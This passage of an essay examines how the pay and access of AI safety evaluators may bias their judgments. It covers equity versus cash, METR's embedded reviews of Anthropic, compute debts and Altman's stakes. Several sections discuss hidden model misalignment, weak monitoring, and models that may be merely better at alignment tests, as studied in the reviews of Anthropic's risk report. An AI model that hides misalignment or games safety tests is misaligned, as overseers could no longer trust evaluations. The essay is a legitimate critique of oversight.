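| Different banks in 2007 and 2008, using scores from before the crisis | 10.6 percent |
| Different banks, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4 percent |
| The same bank in different years, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2 percent |

A 13.2 percent reduction would lower the average loss on a bad day from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, though Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of the crisis results.

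A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant culture. But after a scare, a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result, though they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate. One of their own findings suggests that culture matters. The banks that did worst in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management in the years that followed, and they did not improve it more than other banks did.

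Even if powerful risk officers prevent losses, we can infer little from that about paying them in a form that ignores the share price. Ellul and Yerramilli used pay as a sign of importance, on the theory that a well-paid officer is harder to push aside. Two risk officers who each earn $1 million in salary and cash bonus would score the same on this measure if their chief executives' pay were equal, even if only one of them owned $5 million of the bank's stock and so had a large marginal stake. The pay figures are also partly guesswork, because banks had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For most of the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner.

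The researchers measured something close to a marginal stake for chief executives: how much their compensation changed with the share price. They detected no relationship between this measure and tail risk. This doesn't show that stock is harmless, because the sample was smaller and the measure covered chief executives instead of risk officers. But the research doesn't provide enough evidence to support an argument for cash pay.

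Ellul and Yerramilli's study is better evidence for giving evaluators senior rank. It also cites earlier research on mortgage lenders, whose loans defaulted less often when the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. An AI company might therefore make its head of safety evaluation a senior executive with direct access to the board, whatever form that person's salary takes. But the banking results concern losses to a bank's own shareholders, so they don't show whether a powerful evaluator would protect people outside the company.

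### Four ways to pay an AI evaluator

Instead of paying in equity or cash, the company could put the same money into a diversified fund, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies. It could also hold back the pay for years and reduce it if harm emerged, as banks do with bonuses. A participant in the 2024 discussion of Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity," which would pay out only if AI safely and massively improved the world.

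The table applies each design to the reviewer with $3 million. It assumes that the reviewer's company makes up 1 percent of the diversified fund, that the deferred pay is in cash, and that windfall equity consists of company shares with a condition attached.

| Form of pay | Loss if a finding cuts the company's value by 10 percent | Loss if an accident halves the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
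| Cash | $0 | $0 |
| Diversified fund | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Deferred cash | $0 | Up to $3 million |
| Windfall equity | $300,000 | Up to $3 million |

The middle column shows the reviewer's financial reason to stay quiet, and the last column shows the financial reason to speak up. Cash removes both, and deferred cash is the only design that removes the reason to stay quiet while strengthening the reason to speak up. If the reviewer thinks a launch has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would wipe out the deferred pay, approving it carries an expected loss of $60,000.

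An evaluator paid in cash still has a reason to please an executive with billions in shares if the evaluator's bonus depends on that executive. AI companies could address this by following the bank rules, under which pay is mostly fixed and the board decides the rest.

A diversified fund protects the reviewer only if bad news affects just one company. Suppose the reviewer has $3 million in a fund with 30 percent of its money in AI-related shares, and an alarming finding about one model makes investors doubt all of them. If those shares fall 10 percent, the reviewer loses $90,000. A fund that excludes AI companies would mostly solve this, though the reviewer might resent missing the boom.

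Deferred pay can bias the investigation after something goes wrong. The evaluator who approved the model is one of the people best able to explain what happened, but could lose $3 million in deferred pay if the company classifies the event as serious harm and traces it to the model. An outside panel could make that decision, but it would still need the evaluator's account, and the evaluator might sincerely remember the warning signs as weaker than they were.

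Windfall equity depends on someone deciding that AI has turned out safe and beneficial. The company can't be that judge, since its own staff would collect the money. OpenAI already plans to have independent experts verify any claim that it has built AGI. A similar panel could rule on safety, but that question is harder and there is no obvious date for answering it, since AI could look beneficial for ten years and then cause a disaster. Waiting longer would make the verdict more reliable, but a distant reward is less useful to an evaluator who has a mortgage to pay now. The condition also doesn't remove the reviewer's financial reason to oppose ordinary delays, because the reviewer still loses $300,000 in any future where the shares pay out.

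Another participant proposed paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then awarding them a huge prize. Someone replied that only people with other income could afford the job, and whoever supplied that income might influence them. A prize for correct warnings would also give evaluators a reason to overestimate danger.

Deferred cash seems best in theory, at least if an independent trustee holds the money. Otherwise the company owes the money itself and might be unable to pay after a serious setback, which again gives the evaluator a stake in its survival. Plain cash is simpler, and a company could start paying it next month.

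### Who pays outside evaluators

An evaluator who works for another organization can avoid the company's pay system altogether. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things such evaluators need. By this it means that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. This is close to Scholl's principle, but Anthropic applies it to outsiders and still grants equity to its own evaluators.

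Anthropic's first arrangement of this kind did not meet the financial part of that standard. In September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside the company to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic would fund the work directly. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither existed yet.

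Under pooled funding, many companies would pay into a fund for evaluators they did not choose. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a version of this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Normally a factory hired and paid its own auditor. For half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

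Much of the original misreporting was probably deliberate, so the result is better evidence about dishonesty than about sincere bias. The researchers also made several changes at once, and the rechecks may have mattered as much as the source of the money. Still, real experiments on who pays the examiner are rare, and the effect in this one was very large.

Letting companies choose their examiner can undermine even a system funded by pooled fees. US banking regulators have long drawn much of their funding from fees on the banks they supervise. In 2007 Countrywide, a mortgage lender that nearly collapsed the following year, switched to a regulator widely seen as more lenient, which then collected Countrywide's fees. If AI companies paid for evaluations through a common fund, they would need a rule that someone else picks the evaluator.

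METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, relies on donations and has traditionally taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its staff therefore have little direct financial reason to protect Anthropic's valuation, but they depend on Anthropic for access to its models.

### Dependence on access

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed an early report on the risk that Claude models would sabotage people's work, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions and answered follow-up questions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. The assessment became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

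EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

Those redactions can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its overall conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers had to trust its judgment about what that evidence showed.

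Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot remove them after a critical report.

An evaluator without equity can therefore still have access and influence to lose. Suppose an organization spends a year learning how one company's systems work and then finds a serious problem. A harsh report might end the access that makes its work valuable and reduce the influence its staff hoped to have, so the evaluator has a reason to prefer the milder of two plausible readings. Some AI safety researchers think most of the conflict of interest remains when a large company grants access to a small organization.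 Others think that holding no equity and not working for the company removes a substantial part of it. Both groups have little evidence beyond their own intuitions.

SE Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many METR staff, because an auditor who had lived with or dated people at a client would be considered to have a conflict of interest. The criticism is serious, but a strict rule might exclude many of the people who understand the technology well enough to evaluate it.

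Working with several companies should help, since an evaluator with four subjects can more easily carry on after losing one. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator published, would help more. Dependence on access hasn't made METR uncritical so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR kept its access and soon got more. But METR has not yet told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep, and doing so would strain the relationship far more.

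### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It argued that the models probably could not do much harm in secret, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, partly because Anthropic had not found it in earlier models and had tested its ability to detect it. It added that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

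Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced the new access terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication.

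The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

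Anthropic and METR could agree about the models of July 2026 and still disagree sharply about their successors, because their reasons differ. If a model is safe because its training worked, a stronger model trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, that reason will stop applying as models improve.

Anthropic's staff, who owned shares in the company they were judging, were more confident than the reviewers, who owned none. Financial bias could explain this gap, but so could several other things.

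Honest experts can disagree widely about this kind of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models better behaved or just better at the tests. The two sides also had different information, since Anthropic's staff work with the models every day and the reviewers had one document. People choose their employers partly by what they already believe, so METR may attract researchers who are harder to reassure. Finding faults also helps an evaluator build a reputation for independence.

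Anthropic's August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," although the company thought the evidence could still have supported "very low." A company that made every judgment to benefit its share price would probably have kept the old rating until after the listing. Subtler bias could still have affected how convincing the staff found their own safeguards.

Repeated errors in one direction would be more telling than a single disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Counting the one in May, three METR reviews in 2026 have found Anthropic more confident than its evidence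 allowed. Three is a small number, and reviewers of a safety case look mainly for overconfidence.

The closer access should at least make the comparison fairer, because differences in information will explain less of any remaining disagreement. But METR reported that much of the evidence it saw in the autumn had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to weigh it. People can disagree honestly about such evidence, but they can also persuade themselves, as the advisers studied by Gneezy and colleagues did.

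## Pressures that remain when personal stakes are removed

METR's evaluators own no shares in Anthropic, and Sam Altman says he owns none directly in OpenAI. Under Altman, OpenAI has raised money and released products about as eagerly as its competitors. If equity were the main reason AI companies move fast, OpenAI should have been noticeably more cautious than them. But Altman's finances are more complicated than they sound, and we should examine them before drawing a conclusion.

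### A chief executive without shares

Fortune (2025) gave Altman's salary as $76,001, about a twentieth of what OpenAI's average employee received in stock that year. The press reported in September 2024 that he would get a very large stake when the company restructured. Altman denied this (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), and a year later OpenAI confirmed that he would get no stake (Sophia, 2025).

Altman does have some indirect financial exposure to OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) summarizes a Vanity Fair interview in which he mentioned a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Even a 0.01% stake would have been worth about $85 million at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

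Altman's investments in other companies matter more. During the Musk trial, a lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the value of several of these stakes at the end of 2025.

| Company | Altman's stake | Deal with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreement on future energy, 2024 |
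| Stripe (payment software) | $633 million | Terms not given |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Terms not given |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion of computing |

The Helion stake may have more than doubled in value since then. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, values it at about $4.1 billion after a funding round in June 2026.

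Altman testified that in late 2022 he suggested to OpenAI's board that the company work with Helion. He said he vouched for the deal but was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026. He rejects the accusation of self-dealing. Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to look into his conduct, and a House committee has asked OpenAI how it prevents conflicts of interest, but neither request establishes wrongdoing.

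Recusal can keep Altman out of a particular contract, but not out of decisions about how fast OpenAI should grow, which affect how much power and how many chips it will buy. According to GeekWire, he testified that "a huge percentage" of his time goes into securing energy and computing. If a safety delay convinced investors that OpenAI would need less electricity, and Helion's value fell by 3 percent, Altman would lose $51 million, based on the end-of-2025 value. That is 170 times what the reviewer with $3 million of equity loses in a 10 percent fall. The real effect could be much smaller, because Helion has also agreed to sell power to Microsoft.

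So Altman is not a clear example of a leader with no financial stake. He may still be mostly right about his own motives. In 2023 he said he had "enough money" but got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job (Fortune, 2023). When the Vanity Fair interviewer asked whether he did it for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and spoke of wanting to have the most impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. A person who wants those things has plenty of reason to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors, and no pay scheme would remove that reason.

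Altman now calls going without equity a mistake, because it made people trust him less. Paying leaders only in cash may therefore not reassure the public, since observers who can't see an ordinary motive may suspect a hidden one. His regret also makes it seem more plausible that OpenAI will grant him shares later, and someone who expects shares already has a reason to care what they will be worth.

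Altman's case shows that a leader can push hard for growth without owning shares in the company, but shares may still make a difference. He might have pushed harder with a 5 percent stake. He has also spent years among investors and employees who own equity, and the employees showed in 2023 that they can threaten to leave.

### A company that has to pay for its computers

OpenAI and Anthropic would need money even if none of their employees owned shares. AI models run on huge numbers of specialized chips, which the companies have to reserve years ahead. Anthropic mostly rents its chips. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

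Leases are only part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the total from an amended prospectus of November 10 and gives the payment schedule. The yearly averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
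| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. The first year's payments would slightly exceed that annual revenue, before salaries. From late 2027, Anthropic would need about 1.7 times its present revenue to cover the payments alone.

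Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not anyone uses the computers. Its customers have committed to far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that by June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. The prospectus states the consequence: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." OpenAI seems to be in a similar position, with $665 billion of purchase commitments, according to a confidential filing that 新智元 cites at second hand.

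Suppose Anthropic delays a new Claude model for three months because of a safety finding, and customers who wanted it go to a competitor. If revenue drops by 20 percent, Anthropic takes in $3.4 billion less that quarter while its computing payments continue at nearly $18 billion.

Anthropic could afford a delay. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, before the stock market listing brought in more. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. A company that leaves itself that much room can survive a delay in normal times, but a dangerous model may turn up in a year when business is already bad.

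Anthropic would have more freedom to stop if it rented computers for shorter periods, but this costs more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. That spending and $2 billion in accounting charges for matching employees' donations helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

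A hypothetical director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust owns no shares and receives no pay from Anthropic. A model has done something worrying in 3 of 200 test runs, and the board must decide whether to delay its launch. The director would lose no money from a delay, but still has a legal duty to weigh stockholders' interests and has read the payment schedule. The director may also share the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it stays ahead commercially.

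A conscientious person could vote to launch for those reasons. But as with the OpenAI Foundation's directors, concern for the institution's money could also lead the director to underestimate the danger by overestimating the chance that the 3 bad runs were an artifact.

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether AI has sped up progress so dramatically that its own safety policy requires extra safety rules. Rijo found new wording in the November 2 version of the company's prospectus, which states that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of such progress. Mowshowitz interprets the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The people making the decision therefore know that a "yes" could slow the work on which the company's future depends, no matter who owns its shares.

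### Colleagues, status and belief in the mission

The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity thought critics were focusing on the wrong source of bias. They listed other pressures on their judgment, including their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting someone's feelings, and the appeal of being among the people who know what is going on. They thought a choice like living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily matters ten times as much as equity.

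A reviewer paid in cash, without equity, still has social ties to the engineers who spent a year on the model. Reporting three bad runs as a real problem would disrupt those colleagues' launch, and if the problem turned out to be an artifact, everyone would remember who had raised it. Working for Anthropic also lets reviewers hold a flattering view of themselves as careful people at the center of something enormous. That view is hard to maintain while concluding that the company should stop.

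Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, has described feeling this kind of pressure himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this "the trap of motivated reasoning" and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. This is one man's account of his own past, but he had little to gain by inventing it.

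None of this shows that equity matters less. The employee ranked the pressures by introspection, which is a poor guide to sincere bias, and owned shares at the time. Money also helps determine who the employee's colleagues are.

Fore writes that Amodei has reportedly worried about whether Anthropic can keep people committed to its mission when the financial rewards are so large. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews. The head of one coaching company defended the expense to Bloomberg by comparing a few thousand dollars with a $200,000 raise. OpenAI's average stock pay is the highest of any technology startup in history, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Pay like that will attract many people who would not otherwise have considered working on AI.

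Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of whom joined mainly because they cared about safety. It raises pay and hires another 1,000, 200 of whom joined for that reason. The proportion has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A reviewer who is worried about safety now has a smaller share of colleagues who will take the worry seriously. The reviewer experiences this as social pressure, but higher pay helped to cause it.

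Money also affects who stays. An employee with serious doubts and $2 million of unvested shares may decide to wait another year. If they stay, they need a reason they can respect, and it is comfortable to believe that the risk is probably manageable.

Lower pay would change who joins Anthropic, but not necessarily toward better judgment. An applicant who wouldn't mind if the stock became worthless might also be the most convinced that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic's values statement praises shared purpose because it lets staff "act swiftly together." In a group that feels this way, asking for a delay means holding back friends who are working for a good cause, which may be harder than costing them money.

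### Why a difference of opinion does not measure bias

A difference of opinion between AI company staff and the public does not necessarily show that the staff are biased. Anthropic published an example in October 2026, in *The AI expectations gap*. In polls taken that August, 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

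Differences in knowledge could explain the entire gap of 52 percentage points. Staff use new models every day, see results before the public does and know what the company plans to build. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap is less likely to come from ignorance of current systems, but staff may still know more about how fast those systems are improving.

The optimism could also come from selection. People who think AI will soon make great discoveries have more reason to apply to Anthropic than people who think it is overhyped. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond.

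A third possibility is that the staff's financial stake biases them. A person with millions in Anthropic stock would like to believe that its products will transform science. But the question was about capability, not safety, and a person who expects very powerful AI may be more frightened of it. Even if the staff turn out to be right by 2030, they may still have been biased, since people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons.

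A company could separate these explanations with an experiment. It would tell applicants for safety review jobs that a lottery would assign half of them equity and the other half cash of the same value. All of them would judge a set of ambiguous test results before the draw, then new sets six months, one year and two years later. Some results would come from models that researchers had trained to misbehave and others from harmless models with faulty tests, so the researchers would know the right answers.

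If the people with equity gradually came to dismiss more of the real problems than the people with cash, equity would be the likely cause, because the lottery should have made the two groups similar in knowledge and outlook. Other comparisons could measure the other influences.

| Comparison | What it would mainly measure |
|---|---|
| New reviewers who draw equity and those who draw cash | Financial stake |
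| Applicants before they start work and similar experts who did not apply | Selection |
| Outside experts with and without the company's internal evidence | Knowledge |
| Reviewers on cash pay and applicants the company narrowly rejected, two years later | Working there, including its social pressures |

The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose reviewers with cash dismiss 20 percent of the real problems and reviewers with equity dismiss 30 percent. If each reviewer judged 20 real problems and reviewers varied only moderately in strictness, about 45 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Making the experiment realistic would be harder, because reviewers who know that a case is an exercise also know that it can't affect the share price. Researchers would have to slip the cases into ordinary work, with the reviewers' consent in advance.

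An easier version would use differences in stock holdings that already exist by luck. Anthropic's valuation rose so fast in 2026 that people who joined a few months apart may hold very different amounts for the same job. If those with more stock were consistently easier to reassure, that would suggest financial bias, though earlier recruits may differ in other ways. There is no well-known example of an AI company running either study.

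### The call to leave

Some critics have concluded that no safeguard inside these companies can be enough. In a letter of October 8, 2026, addressed partly to researchers he had trained, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the research and advocacy nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to the dropped pause commitments. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

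The critics' argument does not require anyone to be greedy. If competition and computing bills push a company to keep going, a trust, a pledge or a cash salary does not remove that pressure. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, since it says it would slow down only if the whole industry did. But it thinks a careful company should stay near the front until there are common rules, whereas Bengio wants people to stop contributing their talent to the race.

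Bengio's own account of motivated reasoning shows a drawback to leaving. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about the risks and half of them resign. The worried share drops from 20 percent to about 11, and the company will probably replace those who left with people who don't mind the risks. The reviewers who remain will hear fewer objections. But people who leave can speak freely, and a large enough group leaving together could slow the company down in a way that scattered resignations do not. Whether leaving does more good than harm depends mostly on how many people leave at once.

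Altman says OpenAI's nonprofit will still govern the company after a listing and that OpenAI will tell investors the mission comes first. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he said, "Then it falls." He also said OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. These are the right things to say, but they are easy to say before the company has public shareholders. Anthropic can point to the evaluators it has let into its offices, although Mowshowitz thought its prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

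The better defense of partial checks is that pressures on judgment add up, so removing one helps even if others remain. In the earlier example of 20 real dangers, evaluators paid in cash missed 4, perhaps because of friendship or faith in the company, but evaluators with equity missed 8. Checks can also work together. Writing down in advance what counts as a failed test limits the influence of colleagues as well as money, and an outside evaluator faces less social pressure because they don't work alongside the engineers every day.

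A partial check does harm if people mistake it for a complete one. When a company calls its overseers "financially disinterested," the public may relax and regulators may delay their own rules. The overseers might also question their own optimism less because they know they have nothing to gain financially.
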